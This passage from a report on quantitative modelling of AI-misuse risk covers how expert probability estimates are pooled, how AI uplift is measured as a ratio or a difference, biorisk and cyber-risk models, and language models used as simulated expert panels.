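| Experts worry about different steps | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| One expert is higher on both steps | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Every expert on the first panel gives the attack a 9% chance of success, but averaging their probabilities at each step and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The experts on the second panel disagree about almost everything, and the same method also gives 25%. This method leaves out the covariance, which measures how far the experts who are high on one step are also high on the other. The covariance is −0.16 for the first panel and +0.16 for the second. Adding it to the 25% gives the mean of the experts' own overall probabilities, which is 9% for the first panel and 41% for the second.

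The error can be much larger for quantities, which have no upper limit. Suppose one expert estimates 1,000 successful attacks a year at $10,000 each, and another estimates 10 at $1 million each. Both expect $10 million in damage a year. The average number of attacks is 505 and the average cost is $505,000, so multiplying the averages gives about $255 million.

In discussing how finely to split a scenario, Murray and colleagues warn that experts may imagine different mechanisms for the same step, and that the combined estimates may then describe no coherent attack. SaferAI's simulation therefore takes every factor in a draw from the same expert. With this method, every draw for the first panel would give 0.09. For the second panel, half of the draws would use Expert A's 0.81 and half Expert B's 0.01, so the mean would be 0.41. The result for the real ransomware panel is a mixture, or linear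 pool, of nine complete opinions about the total risk.

SaferAI also avoids averaging the experts' best guesses directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains that such an average is not a meaningful statistic of the mixture. However, for each estimate, SaferAI takes a plain mean across its simulated experts (language models prompted to answer as specialists), so the problem of order could return there.

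Sampling one expert at a time can preserve errors that averaging each step would cancel. If the true chance of each step on the first panel were 50%, and the experts had merely erred in opposite directions, the right answer would be 25% and both of their products would be wrong. Averaging each step would also let the analyst give a phishing specialist more weight on phishing and a malware specialist more weight on malware. SaferAI's rule is better when each expert has a consistent picture of the attack. That seems likely for estimates of AI's effect, since someone who thinks a model helps criminals a great deal will probably raise several factors at once.

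### Why no rule has every attractive property

The second panel also shows that the result can depend on whether the analyst pools the experts' probabilities before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose the experts learn that the attackers have completed the first step. If the analyst pools first, the chance of both steps is 41% and the chance of the first is 50%, so the chance of the second given the first is 0.41/0.5, or 82%. If each expert updates first, their probabilities for the second step are 90% and 10%, and the mean is 50%.

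A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating on new evidence before pooling gives the same result as updating afterward. The logarithmic pool has this property if the analyst applies it to the full list of outcomes, but the mean does not. Dietrich and List think that violations invite manipulation, because someone could change the group's opinion by choosing when to reveal a fact. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, find that the logarithmic pool is more compatible with Bayesian updating than the mean, even when they relax the assumption that everyone started from the same probabilities.

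Elkin and Pettigrew are less troubled by the mean's failure. They imagine two equally good judges of horses, one who thought a horse had probably won yesterday's race and one who thought it had probably lost. If it turns out that the horse won, the first judge has earned more trust, so the weights should change. The 82% above comes from such a change. Expert A gave the first step 90% and Expert B gave it 10%, so its success shifts their weights from equal to 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In a chain, the experts answer every question after the first on the assumption that the earlier steps worked. Using equal weights at every step leaves out what that assumption implies about who was right.

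Unlike the logarithmic pool, the mean satisfies marginalisation, which means that the analyst gets the same answer by pooling the experts' figures for a broad outcome as by pooling the figures for its parts and adding them up. On the first panel, where both experts give the attack a 9% chance, the logarithmic pool gives 9% if the possible outcomes are success and failure. But if the analyst splits failure into failure at the first step and failure at the second, the pool gives the attack a 19% chance, even though neither expert has changed their opinion. This is a serious drawback for a risk model, in which the analyst decides how finely to divide the outcomes.

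The analyst can also divide the outcomes more finely, pooling over all four combinations of each step working or failing. If both experts consider the two steps independent, the logarithmic pool then gives a third answer, 25%, which is the same as pooling each step separately and multiplying. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) lists this as an advantage of the rule, because it preserves the experts' judgement that the steps are independent. The mean does not preserve that judgement, which is why it gave 82% for a second step that neither expert thought depended on the first.

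If there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that preserve unanimous opinions and also set each outcome's probability from the experts' answers about that outcome alone. But a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one expert gets all the weight, so a rule with all three properties has to ignore the rest of the panel.

Some statisticians have replied that the conflict is harmless. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts the argument of Lindley and of Genest and Zidek that a pooled distribution is not any individual's belief and needn't behave like one. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) denies that marginalisation is a virtue. In its example, a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial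 possibility seriously, the man should disregard that professor's answer about where Nixon lives, which he can't do under a rule that uses only the answers about New Jersey.

### When the panel splits into two camps

A pooled estimate can be one that no expert holds. In the Cybench workshop, the five experts' final answers for the hardest puzzle were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%. Their mean is 58%, although no one gave an answer between 38% and 70%. The median is 70%, which two experts gave, but it depends on which group is larger. If one of those two had said 38% instead, the median would have fallen to 38% and the mean only to 52%.

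The camps are further apart on AI catastrophe. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group put the probability at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If each group counts as one expert, the mean is about 10% and the logarithmic pool is 1.7%, but neither group believes either number. A government that saw only the 10% might plan for a moderate risk, whereas the split suggests that the risk is either large or very small and that finding out which would be worth spending a lot of money on.

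Rules for pooling whole distributions can hide a split in the same way. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* compares averaging the experts' probabilities for each value with averaging their values at each probability. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that yearly damage will be between $8 million and $12 million, and another that it will be between $80 million and $120 million. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives $44 million to $66 million, a range in which neither expert expects the damage to fall. Averaging the probabilities, as SaferAI's mixture does, keeps two peaks, and the split is lost only if someone reduces the mixture to its mean.

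For a catastrophe scenario, the mean is the easiest rule to defend when the experts represent rival accounts of the world and the purpose is to estimate expected harm. Most of the risk can come from a small chance that the most worried expert is right, and the mean preserves that chance. But she may have misread the question. If four experts say 1% and a fifth writes 50% because she has no idea, the mean is 10.8%, the logarithmic pool 2.5% and the median 1%. The analyst should ask the fifth expert what she meant before deciding how much weight to give her answer.

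The median describes a typical expert's view well, and a few careless answers have little effect on it. It is a poor basis for estimating expected harm, because on the five-person panel it would be 1% whether the highest answer was 25% or 95%. A trimmed mean has a similar weakness because it automatically discards the highest answer, which on a question about catastrophe may be the best reasoned.

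The logarithmic pool makes sense if the experts have shared their evidence and their estimates are about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The analyst then has to settle on a list of outcomes and decide how to handle probabilities of zero. Extremising also needs a record of resolved questions, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophes.

The organisers should choose a pooling rule before they see the estimates. Someone who had already seen the five answers could extremise to report a reassuring 0.17% or take the mean to report an alarming 6.28%, and could cite respectable research for either choice. Publishing the individual answers would let readers redo the calculation with a different rule.

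## How is the risk added by AI estimated from two elicited figures?

Whichever pooling rule an analyst picks, the result is the size of a risk, not the part of it that comes from AI. To estimate that part she needs two figures: the baseline risk p₀, and the risk p₁ when attackers have a model of a stated capability. She can then report the uplift as a difference or as a ratio:

difference = p₁ − p₀,

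ratio = p₁/p₀.

The two measures can rank the same scenarios in opposite orders, as with these two invented annual risks:

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large fraud | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| An act of sabotage | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 points | 10 |

AI multiplies the chance of sabotage by ten and the chance of fraud by only 1.5, but it raises the chance of fraud by more than 100 times as many percentage points. A government deciding what to spend on prevention needs the percentage-point increase, because it shows how much extra harm to expect. It must also account for the size of each harm. If the fraud would cost $1 million and the sabotage $1 billion, AI adds $100,000 a year to expected fraud losses and $900,000 to expected sabotage losses, so preventing sabotage is the higher priority.

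The ratio is better for judging how much a model helps attackers. It is also easier to combine, since the ratios for separate factors multiply just as the factors do. But it makes a small increase sound large when the baseline is tiny. "Ten times as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 10%, or from one in a billion to one in 100 million.

### Medians do not subtract

With a panel, the analyst has a pair of figures from each expert, and it matters whether she compares them before or after pooling. Here is an invented panel of three:

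| | Baseline | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4 points | 15 |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 1.3 |
| Expert C | 2% | 2.1% | 0.1 points | 1.05 |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 1.3 |

Two of the three experts think AI adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk, but the median risk rises by 1.2 points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, a factor of five. The median baseline is Expert B's answer and the median with AI is Expert A's, so the difference between them includes the two experts' disagreement as well as the effect of AI.

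The mean of the three experts' differences equals the difference between their mean risks, which isn't generally true of medians. Both are 0.53 points here. Similarly, the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, and both are 2.8. An analyst who prefers medians should calculate each expert's change first and then take the median of the changes.

The same thing happens with real panels. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes 65 people who forecast the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak, then forecast it again after learning the results of a laboratory trial. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 didn't change them and nine raised them. The median change was therefore zero, even though the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

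### The 2025 survey of biological risk

The best-known pair of figures for AI and biological risk is also a pair of medians. They come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which Williams, Righetti and colleagues published in July 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which conducted the study, 27 of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two.

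The participants first estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what language models could do by early 2026. The experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top-performing team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Several of the other assumptions raised it about as much. The superforecasters' results were similar.

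The capability in the question may not explain the whole increase. An expert who supposes that AI has caught up with the virologists by early 2026 may also suppose that AI in general has advanced faster than she expected, and raise her estimate for that reason too.

Individual estimates also vary widely around the medians. Parry and colleagues later put almost the same question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, though they also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

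The experts surveyed gave a median risk of 1.25% for a scenario in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task. Their median fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that frontier models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaking, and that major economies required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

Compared with the 0.3% baseline, the safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a cut of almost 90%. But screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so a baseline with screening would be lower than 0.3%. If it were 0.2%, AI would still double the risk with both measures in force. The experts' answers suggest that the total risk would fall substantially, but they show less about how much of AI's contribution would remain.

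### From capable novices to attack risk

The survey participants estimated the risk of an epidemic directly from a test result. Righetti (2025) estimates this kind of risk in steps in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. The report covers individuals and very small groups who try to cause an epidemic, which Righetti defines as one that causes at least 10,000 deaths.

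The model multiplies six factors:

1. the number of people with a given education and enough money
2. the share of them who could do the technical work
3. the share of those who would also succeed outside a laboratory, without anyone stopping them
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four separately for biology PhDs, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else with the means. The scenario begins with a randomised trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who succeed at the technical work by 10 percentage points. These are the central estimates, with arrows where AI changes them:

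| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the technical work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would succeed outside a laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The scenario also assumes that AI helps with planning, but the third row stays the same. Righetti expects the newly capable graduates to cancel out this help, because they would on average be less able than those who could already do the work.

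Only the first row is based on anything like a count, because the United States has good education statistics that Righetti could scale up to the world. For the share who would try, Righetti compared several rough estimates. Case studies of past terrorists suggested about 0.01 per million people a year. Attempts to assassinate American presidents, used as a reference class (a set of comparable events with better records), suggested about 0.1. Answers from the 2025 survey went as high as 100 per million, but Righetti gave them less weight because some forecasters seemed to have misread the question. For science graduates, Righetti chose 0.03, which lies between the case studies and the reference class, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3.

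Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20%, with or without AI. In the simulation, the annual risk of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02 to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15 to 12.75%). Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The number of people capable of an attack grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers much less likely than PhDs to try. Parry's forecasters also expected risk to grow more slowly than skill. They imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices with language models completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of novices without them. This was a fivefold increase in skill, but their median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little over twofold.

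Multiplying Righetti's central estimates by hand gives risks of 0.16% and 1.14%, close to the simulated results. Changing one row at a time shows where the increase comes from:

| Changes included | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| More science graduates can do the work | 0.47% |
| More PhDs and others can do it too | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others are also more willing to try | 1.14% |

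The trial result accounts for about a third of the increase. The rest depends on assuming that AI good enough to help graduates would also help the other groups, and that more people would make the attempt if they thought it might work. Both assumptions are plausible, but a trial with science graduates would test neither. One reviewer of the model considered raising the willingness figures but decided that was too speculative.

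The order of the changes also matters. Doubling willingness first, when few graduates could do the work, would add 0.04 points. Doubling it last adds 0.45 points because by then far more people could do the work. Righetti therefore warns that adding up the effects of separate changes may badly underestimate the total.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% without AI to 0.6% with it, although they had seen Righetti's estimates first and may have stayed close to them. The six experts' medians are misleading in the way described earlier. Their risk of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. Dividing expected deaths by risk implies that AI would cut the deaths in an average epidemic from 2.5 million to 1.2 million. This drop comes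 from taking the median of each list of answers separately, and nothing in the scenario would cause it.

Righetti's estimate gives the larger ratio, seven against five, but the survey gives the larger difference, 1.2 percentage points against 0.9. One likely reason is that the survey's baseline includes laboratory accidents, which Righetti left out. Including a risk that AI doesn't affect lowers the ratio but doesn't change the difference. For example, if accidents make up half of the survey's 0.3% baseline and AI has no effect on them, the risk of a deliberate epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.35%. That is a ninefold increase, but the difference is still 1.2 points.

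The similar results support each other only modestly, because Righetti helped write the survey and used some of its answers in the model.

### Nine cyber models and two apparent decreases

SaferAI reports uplift as the ratio of mean annual damage with AI to mean baseline damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives results for the AI of late 2025, when the best models solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing and email fraud by amateurs, and fell in two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large businesses. The estimates were higher for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The SaferAI team calls these results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

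Because the ratios for the separate factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and SaferAI uses this to divide the uplift among them. If rᵢ is the ratio for factor i, its share is

ln rᵢ / Σ |ln rⱼ|.

In the invented example given earlier, the number of attempts rose by half and the success rate of each of four steps rose by a fifth, so the attempts account for 36% of the uplift and each step for 16%. No single factor dominates across SaferAI's nine models. For data theft and extortion, the estimated chance of success did not rise, but the number of attacks grew enough to raise the total risk.

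The paired ransomware scenarios show no clear sign that AI lets the same attackers attack bigger victims. In the scenarios with AI, more gangs attacked small businesses, but the number attacking large ones barely changed. The results for sabotage were mixed.

The two decreases are odd, because attackers who find a tool unhelpful can stop using it. Better defences can't explain them, since the models hold defences fixed. They seem to come from the simulated experts who estimated AI's effect in all nine models. SaferAI traces the decreases to two features of these experts' answers.

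The simulated experts wrote that current AI might mislead attackers or slow them down, though they granted that a top state agency could probably limit the problem. They also saw the baseline ranges, many of which have a long tail of high values, but often replaced them with much narrower and more symmetrical ones, which lowered the mean.

The earlier PERT example used a damage range of $50,000 to $550,000, with a peak of $150,000 and a mean of $200,000. Suppose a simulated expert raises the peak to $160,000 to reflect a slight increase in damage from AI, but gives a minimum of $100,000 and a maximum of $220,000. The mean then falls by 20%, to $160,000. In the espionage model, all four main factors fell. If each fell by 20% in this way, the total would drop by 59%, even though every best guess had gone up.

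The narrowing probably shrank some of the seven increases too, so any of them, including the phishing figure, may be too low. SaferAI could avoid this by asking for the ratio itself and multiplying every draw from the baseline by it, so that the estimate with AI keeps the baseline's long tail. Human experts estimated only the ransomware attack on a small business, and they expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, some more than ten times as large.

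### How uncertain is a fivefold increase?

SaferAI's charts show a range around each ratio, but the range reflects uncertainty only in the estimate with AI. The baseline is fixed at its mean. Including the uncertainty in both figures can make the range far wider.

Suppose the survey's two estimates, 0.3% and 1.5%, each have a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth. The ranges are then 0.03% to 3% and 0.15% to 15%. This assumption is not extreme, since Righetti's two ranges are nearly as wide. Suppose also that the errors are lognormal, so an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

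The width of the range for the ratio depends on whether the two errors go together. If each figure is uncertain by a factor k, and the logarithms of the errors have a correlation of ρ, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of

k^√(2(1 − ρ)).

With k = 10, the results are:

| Correlation | Uncertainty factor | 90% range for the ratio | Chance that AI raises the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0.2 to 130 | 79% |
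| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 to 50 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 to 14 | 99.5% |

If the errors in the experts' two figures are independent, the figures are compatible with AI multiplying the risk by 130 or cutting it by four-fifths. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the same figures imply that AI almost certainly raises the risk, probably by a factor of between two and 14.

A high correlation seems more realistic when the same people supply both figures. Someone who overestimates how many people want to start an epidemic will make the same mistake in both figures, and it will cancel out of the ratio. An error about what AI can do affects only the figure with AI, so it doesn't cancel. If the baseline comes from police statistics and the figure with AI from a panel that never saw them, fewer of the errors will match.

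The two figures can also agree because of anchoring. An expert who sees a baseline of 25%, as in the Cybench workshop, may just add a little to it. Her ratio will then look precise only because she didn't judge the second figure separately.

Correlation between the errors in the two estimates reduces uncertainty about their difference much less than uncertainty about their ratio. Even if the errors matched perfectly and the ratio were exactly five, the risks could be 0.03% without AI and 0.15% with it, or 3% and 15%. AI would add 0.12 percentage points in the first case and 12 in the second. Experts can therefore know quite well how many times AI multiplies a risk while having little idea how much harm it will add, and a cost-benefit calculation needs the added harm.

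Readers who see only the two ranges can't tell which case applies. Righetti puts the increase at about 1 percentage point, with a range from 0.1 to 10, although the two ranges overlap between 0.15% and 1.4%, which might suggest that AI could make no difference. Subtracting the low ends from each other and the high ends from each other gives roughly Righetti's range for the increase, but this method is right only if the errors match closely. Panel organisers could resolve this by publishing each expert's two answers as a pair, or by asking for the ratio directly, with its own range.

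### Which AI is already in the baseline?

These calculations assume a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help, and each year less data describes such a world. SaferAI defines its baseline as a world where any AI the attackers have cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task used in the study. To approximate this baseline, it relied on statistics from roughly the previous two or three years. Even GPT-4o, a leading model in May 2024, solved only 12.5% of Cybench tasks.

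Old statistics exclude AI's effect on crime, but they also exclude later changes in gangs, ransom payments and defences. Recent statistics include both. If AI has already raised the yearly damage from a crime from $6 million to $9 million, and experts think AI doubles the damage compared with no AI, the right figure is $12 million. An analyst who doubles the recent figure will get $18 million, because she counts the increase AI has already caused twice.

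The 2025 survey's baseline was never free of AI. It was an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it included whatever chance the experts gave to AI becoming dangerous by then. For a consistent forecaster,

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × p,

where q is the chance that AI matches the virologists by early 2026 and p is the risk if it doesn't. If q is 10%, then p is 0.17%, and the capability multiplies the risk by nine instead of five. The chance q can't be more than 20%, because a fifth of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Medians from different people needn't obey this equation, but it shows that an unconditional baseline makes the capability look less important than the same forecaster thinks it is.

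The condition was met by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on the test, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. If the experts held to their conditional forecast, they would now put the risk at 1.5%, and the capability would add nothing further because that figure already includes it. Yet Parry's 77 forecasters, whom the institute surveyed after this result, still gave a median of 0.3%, so the fivefold increase did not appear in their forecasts. They were a different group, and may not have known about o3's score or may have thought it less important.

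Researchers running trials face the same choice of baseline. In the trial that Righetti imagines, the control group can use AI about as good as the best models of 2023. In the trial whose results Parry's forecasters predicted, the control group had the internet but no language models. Suppose 1% of novices succeed with no AI, 4% with the AI of 2023 and 11% with the newest models. The uplift from the newest models would be 7 percentage points measured against the AI of 2023, and 10 measured against no AI.

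A company deciding whether to release a model may also want to compare the risk after release with the risk from the tools attackers already have, including its rivals' models. Suppose the annual risk of some attack is 0.3% without AI, 1.2% with the models now available and 1.5% once the new one is out. The new model raises the risk by a quarter, while all AI models together, including the new one, make it five times what it would be without AI. The increase from the new model is the relevant figure if the company can control only its own release.

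However, if every company reasons this way, no one is responsible for the total increase in risk. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 17.5% together multiply it by about five, even though no single increase looks alarming. Two companies that release equally capable models on the same day can each claim to have added nothing, because the other's model would have been available anyway. Measuring every release against a fixed year, as Righetti does with 2023, would reveal the accumulated increase, but experts would have to keep estimating what attackers could do with that year's tools, even after most people had stopped using them.

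## Can language models stand in for the expert panel?

Keeping risk estimates up to date takes far more answers than human experts have time to give. One scenario can take a panel up to a month of part-time work, and SaferAI's nine cyber models need thousands of estimates. In *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026), Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz cite a 1990 study of accident risks at five American nuclear plants, which took several hundred experts several years. At that pace, an AI developer would replace its model long before finishing the risk estimate.

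SaferAI asked human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its nine scenarios. For all nine, it used simulated experts, which are language models prompted to act as specialists. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, five simulated experts running on GPT-5.1 produced all their estimates in 11 minutes for about $11.

### How a simulated panel works

SaferAI prompts the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary experts. One persona is a "Red Team Operator" who has led practice attacks on Fortune 500 companies, cares about stealth and judges ideas by what works in practice.

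The prompts first give the model a persona and the baseline figure. The model then breaks the benchmark task into steps, works out what else an AI that could solve the task would be able to do, and makes an initial estimate. Next it considers whether its range is too narrow or too wide and what the figures would imply in the real world, before giving a final estimate with reasons. SaferAI takes the plain mean of the five answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains that SaferAI dropped a second round because it made little difference in early trials. A human cybersecurity expert checked all the results for implausible values.

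Lorenz and Fritz keep the second round. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and summarises the simulated experts' estimates and arguments without attribution, and each expert then revises its answer.

Different personas running on the same model give similar estimates, so using five of them is more like asking one adviser five times than consulting five advisers. In the repeated ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

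### SaferAI's comparison with human experts

SaferAI compared its simulated experts with the nine people on its ransomware panel. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the panel's, by up to 70%.

Gaps in the quantities can change the total risk much more than gaps in the probabilities. If six probabilities were each 6% too low, their product would be 31% too low. If just two quantities were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 11. This helps explain why the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

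The close match on probabilities is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups saw the same baselines. Suppose the baseline for a step is 70%, the human experts say 80% and the simulated experts say 75%. The simulated figure is only about 6% lower, but it implies half the uplift (5 percentage points instead of 10). Comparing each group's change from the baseline would be a stricter test.

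The gap in total risk may partly reflect a real difference of opinion. According to Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts doubted that an AI able to solve every Cybench puzzle would help criminals much, because the benchmark contains only puzzles. One of the two human groups in the Cybench workshop made the same argument, and it may be correct.

Other differences are harder to defend. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, although the prompt stated that an AI able to solve a harder task could also solve the easier ones. SaferAI suggests that they may have reacted to how relevant each task looked, or that its own ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give risk estimates that rose steadily with task difficulty.

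The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human experts' did. This could mean that the simulated experts had good reasons to agree, but the personas had little effect, so it is more likely that the simulated experts were too similar to one another. Either way, a risk model that treats the spread of estimates as uncertainty will produce a narrower range with the simulated experts than with the human panel.

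### Three tests without the right answers

Nobody knows the true success rate of an AI-assisted ransomware gang, so Lorenz and Fritz look for tests that a reliable estimator ought to pass. Such an estimator should be accurate and well calibrated on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it receives relevant evidence. Lorenz and Fritz count agreement with human panels only as supporting evidence, because the humans may be wrong.

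For the calibration test, they used the published scores of AI agents on three benchmarks. Cybench and BountyBench are the two that SaferAI uses. The third, CyberGym, asks agents to write code that triggers known flaws in open-source software. Lorenz and Fritz hid one score at a time and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest:

| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores | Average error | Error from guessing the mean of the other agents |
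|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95 to 0.97 | 5.7 to 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91 to 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 points | 16.7 points |

The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were well calibrated, with an average gap of 1.6 to 4.1 points between predicted and actual success rates. Memory doesn't explain the results, because the errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench scores without showing them any other scores.

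The stated ranges did worse than the estimates. They contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On CyberGym, miscalibration was largest when the hidden agent was better than every agent the simulated experts had seen. Risk modellers need estimates for that situation because they ask about AI more capable than any criminals have used so far.

When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks for the evidence test, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. A negative correlation is unsurprising because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so anyone who guesses near that average will guess slightly lower for the best agents than for the worst.

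Most of the improvement came from restoring the agents' names, while describing the benchmark hardly helped. The simulated experts' estimates evidently draw on information about which AI systems are better than others. That is useful, but it shows little about whether simulated experts can accurately estimate how many people will join a ransomware gang.

### Agreement that depends on the model

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the two human studies of cyber risk. On the Cybench workshop's questions, the two human groups had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was 5 points from the more worried group, so it was at least 11.6 points from the other. Because the two groups disagreed this much, GPT-5.1's closeness to one of them is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

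On the ransomware questions, the simulated experts again matched the human probabilities well but not the quantities. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI, as multiples of the baseline:

| | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 79 |

The last column is only a rough guide because it multiplies medians, but the two models' figures there differ by a factor of about 19. Both models' answers included the same reasons why the number of gangs couldn't grow without limit, including police action and a shortage of places in the big ransomware operations. Their estimates of that limit were very different, and the written reasons don't show which is right.

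An analyst also cannot correct simulated experts by multiplying their answers by a fixed amount. SaferAI's simulated experts, which ran on one Claude model, estimated much less growth than the human panel, while another Claude model estimated much more.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested the models outside computer crime, against a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the specialists' 120 mm. The study is old enough that Lorenz and Fritz can't rule out its results having been in the models' training data. The experiment also showed that simulated panels have the advantage of being able to take in new evidence without reconvening the experts. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28%.

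### Catastrophe forecasts every week

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is designed mainly for regular updating. Since September 2026 it has published weekly forecasts of whole outcomes, such as a global catastrophe, instead of the steps in a scenario. Each model in the ensemble searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The models don't take on personas or discuss their answers.

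At launch the ensemble consisted of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. They were the highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. The published figure is their median. These are the forecasts from 10 September for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people, alongside the answers that the institute's human experts on LEAP gave to a similar question a few months earlier:

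| | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

AIRO's forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%, while the experts' was 4.2%. Forecasts also varied within the ensemble, where the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

AIRO also asks conditional questions. Each model forecasts the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the probability of catastrophe assuming progress is faster or slower than expected. Given a score at the 75th percentile of the models' own forecasts, the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. A human panel could also answer such questions, but not every week.

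The Forecasting Research Institute justifies using models by their record on ForecastBench, its test of forecasts about real events. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead. By July 2026 several AI systems had caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, scored higher than the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

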